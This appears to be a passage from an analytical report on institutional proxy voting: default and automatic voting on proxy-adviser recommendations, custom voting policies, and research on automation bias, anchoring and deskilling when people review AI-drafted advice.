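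In 2022, the SEC withdrew the supplement, including its advice about automatic submission, and rescinded most of the rules it had imposed on proxy advisers in 2020. Hu and colleagues describe the legal status of those rules as unsettled because appeals courts have issued conflicting decisions. The 2019 guidance, with its less specific suggestion to sample pre-filled votes, stayed in place. Brian Daly, the SEC official who has remarked on the effort of overriding a default, drew on it in his January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*.

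### When following is sensible

Funds have a good reason not to research every vote. The average fund in the Glass Lewis data held about $1.9 million of each company's shares. If the right outcome on a proposal would raise the company's value by 1%, that fund would gain $19,000. If the fund's vote has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, the expected gain from voting correctly is $19, which would not pay for an hour of an analyst's time. An institution with many funds can share one analyst's work among them, but researching a routine item at a small holding will often still cost more than the expected gain.

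Investors who are free not to vote often abstain. *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) finds that only 44% of institutional managers such as hedge funds, activists and private wealth firms vote on executive pay. Those with small positions tended to abstain or side with management, while those with large positions used their votes to monitor companies more closely. Mutual funds tended to follow ISS. This suggests that some robo-voting comes from investors who feel they have to vote and want the cheapest respectable way to do it. Yet under the SEC's 2019 guidance, an investment adviser can agree with its clients to vote only in limited circumstances, or not at all.

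The fund industry denies that funds vote mechanically. *Funds and Proxy Voting*, from ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, reports that funds supported almost 94% of management proposals in 2017, while ISS supported about 93%. These totals would look much the same whether funds copied ISS or agreed with it on routine business.

Some evidence suggests that independent research pays off. In their 2013 post, Iliev and Lowry reported that the most passive voters earned lower returns, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their later published paper reported higher risk-adjusted returns for active voters. However, well-staffed firms may be better at both voting and picking shares, so the result does not show that a fund would gain by voting more actively.

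The case for following ISS also depends on the quality of its advice. In the 2013 post, Iliev and Lowry suggested that ISS could save money by applying fixed rules to all companies, and active voters disagreed with ISS most on issues where it nearly always opposed management. On those issues, an investor who follows ISS by default is least likely to be getting a judgement about the particular company.

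### Whether a custom policy restores choice

Most clients of proxy advisers wrote their own voting instructions, which is a strong reply to the charge that they vote on autopilot. ISS says about 90% of shares are tied to custom policies, a figure that FGS Global's *What ongoing proxy advisor changes mean for companies* repeats. Glass Lewis's clients are similar. In Hu and colleagues' data, about 80% of funds had custom recommendations, and larger funds were more likely to have them.

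"Customised" policies vary widely, however. Glass Lewis classes its clients' policies as low, medium or high customisation, and a low-level policy makes only a few changes to the benchmark. Funds at institutions with low-level policies still matched the benchmark on every item on 80–90% of automatic ballots. Institutions with medium or high customisation were plainly not copying the benchmark, since their funds matched it on every item on only 67% of automatic ballots, and on about half when the meeting included an environmental or social proposal.

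But they were not reviewing those ballots either, since the platform submitted them automatically. Researchers have often taken disagreement with the benchmark as a sign that an investor did its own research. These figures show that this can be wrong, because a fund can disagree with Glass Lewis hundreds of times a year under a policy it wrote once.

Hu and colleagues explain what a custom policy does with a simple model, in which the value to a fund of voting "For" is proportional to *X* + *βY*. *X* is the proposal's value to any shareholder, *Y* is another quality the fund cares about, and *β* is how much it cares about *Y*. In the election of a director who sits on many boards, *X* might reflect how well he monitors management, and *Y* whether the board oversees environmental risks. A fund with a high *β* might support him even though the benchmark policy opposes busy directors.

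A benchmark recommendation gives the fund a rough estimate of *X*. A custom recommendation gives it a rough estimate of *X* + *βY*, which is closer to what the fund wants to know. The fund can also pay for its own research to get a better estimate of both. If it does no research, it follows whichever recommendation it receives. A custom policy at least makes that unreviewed vote fit the fund's aims.

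A custom policy doesn't make the estimate of *X* more accurate. In the 20 May example, the fund could have written its own rule against double share awards. It would then have voted against the pay plan on principle, but it would still have been wrong about why the chief executive received the second award. Customisation lets investors choose their values in advance, but somebody still has to check whether the facts of a case fit the rule.

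Hu and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether customisation frees up time for that check. Within the same fund family, funds with custom policies were less likely to vote by hand than funds without them. But when a meeting was contentious, customising funds increased their manual voting more than the others did. They can also set alerts for particular kinds of proposal, and a conflict between the custom and benchmark recommendations can serve as a warning. So a custom policy can help an investor concentrate on difficult votes, as long as someone responds to the alerts.

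The data come from before 2018, and Hu and colleagues could not see the policies themselves. They did find that only one institution changed its type of policy between 2020 and 2022. Clients may have revised their rules in that time without changing type, but investors rarely appear to revisit the decision to customise.

Hu and colleagues warn that banning pre-filled ballots could backfire, because investors forced to review every item would have less time for the important ones and less reason to write a custom policy. This is a fair objection to a complete ban, but it has less force against the SEC's 2019 idea, which covered only contested matters. Much would depend on how "contested" was defined. Glass Lewis opposed management on at least one item at nearly 45% of the meetings in the sample, so a rule triggered by any such disagreement would send a large number of ballots back to people.

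### Standing instructions from individual shareholders

Companies have begun to use defaults in their own favour. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, describes programmes in which individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. In September 2026 SEC staff cleared a version Tesla designed and said any company could run a programme the same way. Goldman Sachs has its own, which lets shareholders change a particular vote or leave the programme.

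Goldman's 2025 vote on executive pay shows how much such a default could matter. About a third of the votes cast went against $80 million in retention bonuses, and holders of roughly a quarter of the shares did not vote. If all those shares had followed the board's recommendation, opposition would have dropped from about 33% to about 25% without anyone changing their mind. In practice only some of those holders would enrol, so the drop would be smaller.

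Individual shareholders at least opt in to this arrangement and know whose advice they are following. Companies don't have to offer them the opposite instruction, to vote against the board. SEC staff have also said that a programme could let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, subject to some conditions. That would bring retail investors closer to the system institutions already use.

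### ISS's influence in the 2026 season

JPMorgan and Wells Fargo's move to their own AI systems, along with White House pressure on proxy advisers, gave reason to expect ISS to lose influence in 2026. In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026) at Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies, looked for signs of this at S&P 500 meetings held between January and June. They compared average support for proposals that ISS backed with average support for those it opposed, and expected the gap to shrink if investors were paying ISS less attention.

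| Type of vote | ISS's position, 2025 and 2026 | Gap in support, 2025 | Gap in support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say on pay | opposed 9.2%, then 8.3% | 26 points | 28 points |
| Uncontested directors | opposed 2.5%, then 3% | 13.3 points | 12.6 points |
| Social proposals | supported 15%, then 13% | 18 points | 24 points |
| Environmental proposals | supported none, then 2 of 34 | no comparison possible | 30 points |
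| Governance proposals by shareholders | supported 55%, then 66% | 35 points | 23 points |

Carter and colleagues conclude that ISS's influence has not waned. The gaps are still large, but the yearly changes are hard to interpret. When ISS opposes fewer pay plans, it probably drops the borderline cases first and still opposes the ones that investors dislike most anyway. The gap would then widen even if investors followed ISS no more than before. The reverse happened with governance proposals. Shareholders filed 61 requests for an independent board chair, up from 19, and ISS became more willing to back governance proposals, including some further from mainstream investor opinion, so average support for the proposals it backed fell.

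The environmental figure is based on only two proposals. The 2026 season shows at most that the departure of two large managers did not visibly reduce the voting gap on executive pay. We cannot tell from it how many of the remaining votes were cast automatically.

### Many investors using the same models

If more investors follow JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, fewer will depend on ISS or Glass Lewis. This ought to produce a wider range of opinions, and the benefit can be large. If 101 investors with equal stakes each independently have a 70% chance of voting correctly on a proposal, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If 60 of them instead vote according to the same recommendation, from a source that is right 80% of the time, the majority will be wrong in one case out of five. The source is more accurate than any individual investor, but the 60 form a majority and all make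 the same mistake when it is wrong.

It is unclear whether investors with separate AI systems would behave more like the 101 or the 60. Iwasaki thinks AI could speed up both unjustified convergence and unjustified divergence in proxy advice. In Lee and Souther's experiment, changing the model or its instructions altered hundreds of answers, so investors who write their own instructions may end up with different votes. But two investors who use the same model with similar instructions could end up with nearly identical votes without knowing it.

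Separate policies would not protect investors from a shared factual error. If a popular model misses the sentence that explains the second share award, a pension fund and a hedge fund with different views on pay will both apply their rules to the wrong facts. The same could happen if investors use different models but buy their data from one supplier.

Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026) attributes the dominance of ISS and Glass Lewis to economies of scale, which may also lead investors to vote alike. Building a leading language model costs far more than setting up a proxy adviser, so most investors will have to build on one of a handful of models. Competition between suppliers does not guarantee variety either. In the theoretical model in *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025), competing advisory firms tailor their advice to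 the average investor's preferences, which can skew the outcome of votes.

Shared models would also give companies a single target to influence. People already try to influence advice that many votes depend on. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) argued that activists could sway corporate elections by gaining control of ISS's recommendations, because so many passive funds follow them mechanically. Companies also adapt to the advice. Iwasaki cites a survey by Edmans and colleagues in which 53% of directors said they had offered a chief executive less pay than they otherwise would have, to avoid a negative recommendation.

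FGS Global, which advises companies on communications, now tells them to run their proxy statements through an AI system before filing so they can fix any red flags. This could make disclosure clearer. It could also lead companies to reword an awkward fact until the model no longer flags it, and if many investors use that model, it wouldn't flag the fact for any of them.

Such a problem would be harder to spot than reliance on ISS. When ISS publishes a recommendation, the company gets a copy and can dispute it, and researchers can compare it with the votes. If 50 investors privately receive the same draft from the same model, there is no common report for anyone to challenge, and the votes would look like 50 independent decisions. Regulators could test for this by giving several investors' systems the same past proposals and checking whether the systems make the same mistakes, but they would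 need the investors' cooperation.

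## Why reviewers approve wrong machine advice

Many votes are submitted without anyone opening the ballot. Even when reviewers have the company's documents and the authority to change the vote, some approve recommendations that the documents contradict. This tendency is called automation bias. Researchers first noticed it in aviation and have also found it in doctors and people checking company data, although the size of the effect varies a great deal between experiments.

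### Wrong statements and missing facts

Suppose the fund in the 20 May example now has an AI system that drafts its votes and an analyst who reads the drafts. The system recommends voting against the pay plan because of the two share awards. It values the second award at $9 million, but the proxy statement lists it at $6 million. An analyst who approves this draft makes an error of commission, which means following wrong advice despite available evidence against it.

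Suppose every figure in the draft is right, but the draft leaves out the company's explanation that the second award replaced shares from the chief executive's last job. The analyst checks the figures, finds no mistake and approves. This is an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Checking every line would not reveal the problem, because every line is true. The analyst would have to ask what else matters to this vote and look for it outside the draft.

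*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software for security flaws, takes this distinction from research on human users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people make both errors with older, non-AI automation in settings such as aviation. In a medical example of commission, cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

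Recent experiments mostly measure errors of commission by planting a wrong answer and counting how many people accept it. They provide less evidence about missing facts like the one in the Abbott proposal.

### Anchoring on the first answer

People tend to give too much weight to the first answer they see, an effect known as anchoring. An analyst who starts from a draft that recommends voting "Against" a pay plan, rather than from the proxy statement, is more likely to ask whether there is a good enough reason to change the draft than whether the plan deserves support.

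*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first on their own and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate. The researchers could then compare each expert's final answer with their unaided one.

Experts sometimes gave a right answer alone, then switched to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of these reversals at about 7% and cite rates of 6% to 11% from other areas of medicine. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one. Reversals were no more frequent on the half of the images that had a time limit, but the resulting errors were larger. Experts who had more experience, or who had been more confident when working alone,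 relied on the AI less.

Moving towards advice is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. At that rate, a doctor who put a patient's risk at 10% and then saw an estimate of 20% would revise it to about 15%. The pathology experts also did better overall with the AI than without it.

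A fund has to vote either for or against a pay plan, so a reviewer can't settle on a position between their own view and the draft's recommendation. If an analyst would have leaned slightly towards "For" and the draft recommends "Against", even a small influence from the draft may be enough to change the vote.

### The effort of building an alternative

Disagreeing with a draft takes far more work than approving it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a much smaller difference in effort. They showed 2,784 American crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task. They scored each person on the last seven tables,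 where four of the figures were wrong.

Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one of the machine's, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer and missed more errors. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, but the same participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics showed no difference. The extra work made people less likely to reject the machine's figures, whether or not the figures were correct.

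The kind of mistake mattered far more:

| Mistake in the AI's figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Typing error or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Number that broke one of the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of mistake by comparing the figure with the table. To catch the third, they had to apply the rules at the bottom of every screen, such as checking whether a number covered the whole company. Counting Japanese outside directors as independent under American rules is a mistake of the third kind, because the number matches the filing but means something else.

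People spent about as long on screens with wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on those with correct ones (55 seconds). Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference either, though the bonus was only £0.75. Attitudes to AI were a better predictor. Among people who had answered a survey about AI at least a week earlier, sceptics let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

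### Reasons that look like evidence

The crowdworkers saw only a number, but a language model can also supply an argument, for example that two awards in one year weaken the link between pay and performance. This is true at many companies, but it doesn't show whether this award replaced shares from an earlier job. A busy analyst may take a well-written argument as a sign that the system considered the case carefully.

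Researchers disagree on how well established it is that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) treats this as a known property of language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The more cautious position seems right, because most experiments compare good advice with bad, or advice with none, without varying the writing style.

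The evidence on explanations in general is better. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations made people rely too much on AI, and other research in which they reduced overreliance because checking the answer was much easier than solving the problem alone. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that written or visual explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes raise trust in wrong answers. In the Abbott example, unlike the chief executive's salary, a paragraph on whether the ownership requirement is "rigorous" is not easy to check.

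An answer on the screen can also discourage people from admitting they don't know. The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) summarises a study by French and Italian researchers in which people relied on flawed AI answers. The share willing to admit ignorance fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence more than doubled. These figures do not separate the effect of fluent wording from the effect of having any answer at all. Voting analysts sometimes should say they don't know enough yet and ask the company a question, and a finished draft makes that easy to skip.

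### Physicians given wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, that closely resembles a professional reviewing a language model's draft. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and critically evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources.

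Half the physicians received the model's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of them. Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the answers, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

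Participants didn't have to read the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial was small, with 22 physicians in each group, and the patients were fictitious. Both groups had access to a model, so the trial also doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what participants achieved without help.

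*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that used a similar design with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points, which suggests that physicians without the cues were still following some of the planted errors.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

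This effect is far larger than the 7% in pathology, but the two studies counted different errors. Rosbach and colleagues counted only answers that an expert had got right alone and then changed, while Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating that followed a wrong suggestion, including some that the radiologist might have got wrong anyway.

### Do better systems make reviewers less careful?

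A reviewer who trusts a system has less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua gives a simple model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, who can either accept the machine's advice or find the right answer for certain with an effort of *C*, measured on the same scale. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the advice is right is below 1 − *C*.

Suppose *C* is 0.1. If a draft is 85% likely to be right, accepting it is worth 0.85 and checking it is worth 0.9, so the reviewer checks and always votes correctly. If the system improves until its drafts are 95% likely to be right, accepting is worth 0.95, so the reviewer stops checking and 5% of the votes are wrong. The more accurate system leads to more wrong votes, even though the reviewer has behaved reasonably. When a reviewer in proxy voting saves effort this way, the client suffers from the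 mistakes.

In the model, a reviewer who underrates the machine does better than one who judges it accurately, because distrust leads to more checking. The sceptical crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. However, the model assumes that any reviewer who makes the effort to check finds the right answer, which is a strong assumption for votes decided case by case.

Dell’Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and had to pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, and told them how accurate their system was. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and adjust for recruiters' characteristics:

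| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Recruiters' decisions were correct | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |

This experiment is weak evidence that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof and Dell'Acqua describes it that way. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% systems could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted how confident the recruiters were, those with the weaker system did better by a margin at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

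The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% system spent about 50% longer. Being told that the system was weaker seems to have made recruiters more careful than they would have been without AI, so the difference does not quite show that good AI made people lazy.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. He points out that the instructions for the two systems differed in several phrases as well as in the percentage, so we can't tell which difference the recruiters responded to. Beck and colleagues, in a later experiment, also found little support for the idea that a good record quickly makes people less careful. They showed some participants three correct figures at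 the start and others three wrong ones, and both groups did equally well afterwards. But three examples may be too few to change habits, and an analyst may see hundreds of sound drafts in a season.

### The personal risk of disagreeing

An analyst who overrides a draft takes more personal risk than one who approves it. An analyst who approves a bad recommendation can point to the system the firm chose, and perhaps to other investors who voted the same way. If an override turns out badly, the analyst made that decision alone. A good override may earn no credit, because nobody sees the mistake it prevented.

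If a wrong override would bring the analyst five times as much blame as a wrong approval, the analyst has reason to override only when the draft is more than 83% likely to be wrong. A client who wants the right vote would prefer an override as soon as that chance passes 50%. Between those two figures, the analyst has good personal reasons to approve a draft they know is probably wrong, so better training in spotting errors would not help.

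The experiments above do little to test this argument about incentives, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters could lose a bonus of at most $20 and the physicians had no real patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. In practice, accountability could strengthen or weaken the bias. Analysts who have to explain only their overrides are safer agreeing with the machine, but having to defend their approvals as well gives them a reason to check its advice.

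### When reviewers reject good advice

Reviewers also reject advice they should accept. The recruiters with near-perfect AI were told that it was right more than 99% of the time, and could have scored almost 100% by following it. They went against it on about 15% of applications and got nearly all of those wrong. Recruiters with the 85% system scored about 74%. Collins concludes that for a simple prediction task like this one, the firm should remove the recruiters.

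Similarly, only 21% of Beck and colleagues' participants correctly judged the AI's figure in a task using a table from BlackBerry. The figure was right, but to see why, participants had to know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that physicians also get less from a good model than they could. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases. Half had access to a language model, and half had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

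Professional pride may explain some of this resistance. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on how much auditors rely on AI-supported advice from specialists. In one, some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skills, to see whether this would make them more open to the advice. The researchers write that they had expected auditors to doubt the algorithms, but came to see the resistance as a response to a threat to the auditors' professional identity (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). An experienced proxy analyst could well react the same way to software that drafts their reports.

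These results suggest that a firm could end up with worse votes if it presses analysts to override more often out of the usual worry that they just click "approve".

### What decides whether review helps

On a vote with two options, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose a system drafts 100 votes and gets 85 right, and a reviewer changes 20 of them. If 12 of the changes are corrections, the number of correct drafts rises to 89. If only five are, it falls to 75. Review improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are right.

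Reviewers are most likely to manage this when they know something the machine doesn't. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had only a short application to judge from, and the best algorithm used such data better than they did. Glass Lewis drew its conclusion about the medical device sale from long experience of how bidders behave. Asking which of these situations a proposal resembles is more useful than asking whether people or machines vote better.

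The quality of the draft also limits how much a reviewer can improve it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the average participant was right on about 67% of the seven scored figures, while accepting all seven would have scored 43%. However, the researchers had deliberately made most of the figures wrong. When a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer can correct at most five votes in 100 and might wrongly change some of the other 95.

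How people use the AI also seems to matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial, later than Goh and colleagues', in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' work. It also cites research suggesting larger gains when physicians have training in AI or work with it in a structured way. But training alone is not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of it.

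Evidence from law is more encouraging. Midwest Frontier AI describes a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota with about 100 upper-level law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some students used AI from the start, and others only to edit their final work. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the early users produced better work faster, and that the benefits lasted after they lost access to the AI. This is some evidence against the idea that starting from a machine's answer always weakens a person's reasoning. But the trial was not designed to test whether students would catch planted errors, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had misled them.

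*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) examines the 2023 launch of an AI platform by the data company FactSet. Financial analysts who adopted it drew on 40% more sources and covered 34% more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. The researchers think the analysts struggled to combine so much varied information, especially when they were already busy. As with the law students, nobody planted wrong advice. The study suggests that a draft can contain more relevant material and still lead to a worse judgement.

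### How far the findings apply to voting

None of these experiments tested proxy analysts or the people who vote shares at investment firms. The study by Beck and colleagues came closest in subject matter, because proxy advisers also extract figures from company reports and have staff check them. Those staff probably catch a garbled number more often than one that doesn't fit the required definition. But they do this work for a living and should do better than crowdworkers, so the 69% miss rate for definition mistakes may not apply to them.

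Like proxy analysts, the physicians in the Pakistan trial were trained professionals with a written case, a language model's reasoned advice and limited time. The trial makes it hard to argue that expertise and a course on AI are enough to protect a reviewer from wrong advice. The size of the effect may not carry over to proxy voting, because a vote on executive pay often can't be right or wrong in the way a diagnosis can.

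On a case-by-case item, nobody may ever learn which vote was right. Analysts could therefore anchor more strongly on the draft, because no fact in the filing will show them that it is wrong. They could also anchor less, if they have firm views on pay and governance and don't mind disagreeing with a machine. We can't tell which from the medical experiments, because they were scored against an agreed answer.

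Auditing may provide closer evidence, because auditors apply professional standards to company documents and must often use judgement. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments on auditors who use generative AI. They predict that automation will make the auditors less motivated by the work itself, and that this will worsen their judgement on a later task.

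## How workload and lost practice weaken review over time

Participants in the automation bias experiments reviewed a machine's advice only briefly, but a proxy analyst does it season after season, and the job can change over that time. When a firm first adopts drafting software, its reviewers still know how to write a recommendation from the proxy statement. Because drafts now cost little, the firm covers more meetings or offers clients more policies. Most drafts turn out to be fine, and a manager looking for savings doesn't replace the reviewers who leave. Those who stay have less time for each item. New recruits start by checking drafts and never learn to write them. The firm also uses its approved drafts to train or test the next version of the software.

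Some claims in this section are better supported than others. The effect of volume and staffing on time per item is simple arithmetic. Evidence from medicine on the loss of skill is mixed. The claims that firms will cut reviewers and that approved errors will reappear in later drafts are predictions.

### Six minutes an item

In a hypothetical example, an investor votes at 3,000 meetings with 10 items each, which makes 30,000 items. Ten people review them for six hours a day over 50 days, a total of 180,000 minutes, or six minutes an item. If the investor halves the staff, each item gets three minutes.

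A reviewer can confirm a chief executive's salary in three minutes, but probably can't read a share plan and the company's defence of it in that time. Three minutes is also an average, and reviewers have less time at the peak of the season. If half the meetings fall within ten working days, five reviewers have 72 seconds for each item in those days.

Producing more drafts has a similar effect. Glass Lewis plans to offer several perspectives on each vote. If a firm wrote four versions of every recommendation and had staff review them all, a reviewer with three minutes for each item would have 45 seconds for each draft.

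Sorting routine items from difficult ones changes the numbers far more than hiring does. Lux and colleagues estimate that management, proxy advisers and investors all agree on around 95% of items. Suppose reviewers spend one minute on each routine item and divide the remaining time equally among the difficult ones:

| Minutes for each difficult item | Ten reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
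| No sorting, equal time for all items | 6 | 3 |
| 5% of items are difficult | 101 | 41 |
| 20% of items are difficult | 26 | 11 |

Five reviewers who sort their work have more time for a difficult item than ten who treat every item alike. But the firm may sort some items wrongly. Abbott's proposal looked ordinary but contained an awkward fact that was easy to miss. If 2% of the 28,500 "routine" items contain a similar fact, 570 difficult items will get one minute each. That would be more than a quarter of all the difficult items.

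The amount of harm done by lack of time is less certain. Time pressure had only a limited effect in the pathology experiment, but the experts there could always see the whole image, whereas a rushed voting reviewer may never open the filing.

Firms may not cut reviewers once drafts look reliable, even though they have a reason to. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, for example, could have added reviewers of their own when they moved to in-house systems.

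### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of a professional skill through lack of practice, comes from colonoscopy. The doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI but still did some colonoscopies without it. They compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this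 6-point drop. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

The study was not randomised, so a change in the season or the patients could explain some of the drop. For example, staff may have started using the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the others. Detection fell at every centre, but The Hospitalist reports that the size of the drop varied greatly.

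Its figures also suggest that the doctors kept finding the more dangerous growths and may mainly have missed less serious ones. Among patients with any adenoma, the average number of advanced adenomas rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Across all colonoscopies, that is about six advanced adenomas per 100 both before and after.

A newer trial did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which does not need confirmation from a laboratory:

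| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had the AI. Six of the 13 did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were unchanged.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance when they used AI, which might explain the Polish result. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marker may search the screen less thoroughly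 when they work without it.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a drop to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

Voting reviewers are more like the Polish doctors, since they would use the software every season. A loss of skill that goes away when people stop using AI would persist in reviewers who never stop. But judging a pay plan depends on knowledge of companies and their incentives, which may fade more slowly or differently than the visual attention needed to find a polyp.

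Evidence from analytical work is less direct. The law students in the Minnesota trial kept their gains after losing access to AI, which is evidence against rapid deskilling, but the trial was too short to show the effects of years of use. Holmstrom and Peters' proposed experiments on auditors may eventually help.

### Analysts who have never written a draft

An experienced reviewer can at least compare a draft with the one they would have written, which is harder for someone who has only ever checked drafts. Writing a recommendation on Abbott's proposal without an AI draft teaches an analyst where companies put awkward facts, which tests they can meet too easily and how often a convincing paragraph proves weak on a second reading. An analyst who starts with a finished draft mainly learns to confirm its figures.

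Drafting software is likely to take over the work that new analysts do first. Collecting and verifying data, the main job of Glass Lewis's seasonal associates, is one of the easiest tasks to automate. If a firm with staff turnover like ISS's stopped teaching people to write drafts, it could still have plenty of skilled reviewers for several seasons, but a decade later it might have few left and nobody to teach recruits.

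This is a conjecture, and the evidence from endoscopy gives it little support. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked at the later independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. The study was small and retrospective. The less experienced doctors in Norway also showed no significant loss after the AI was removed.

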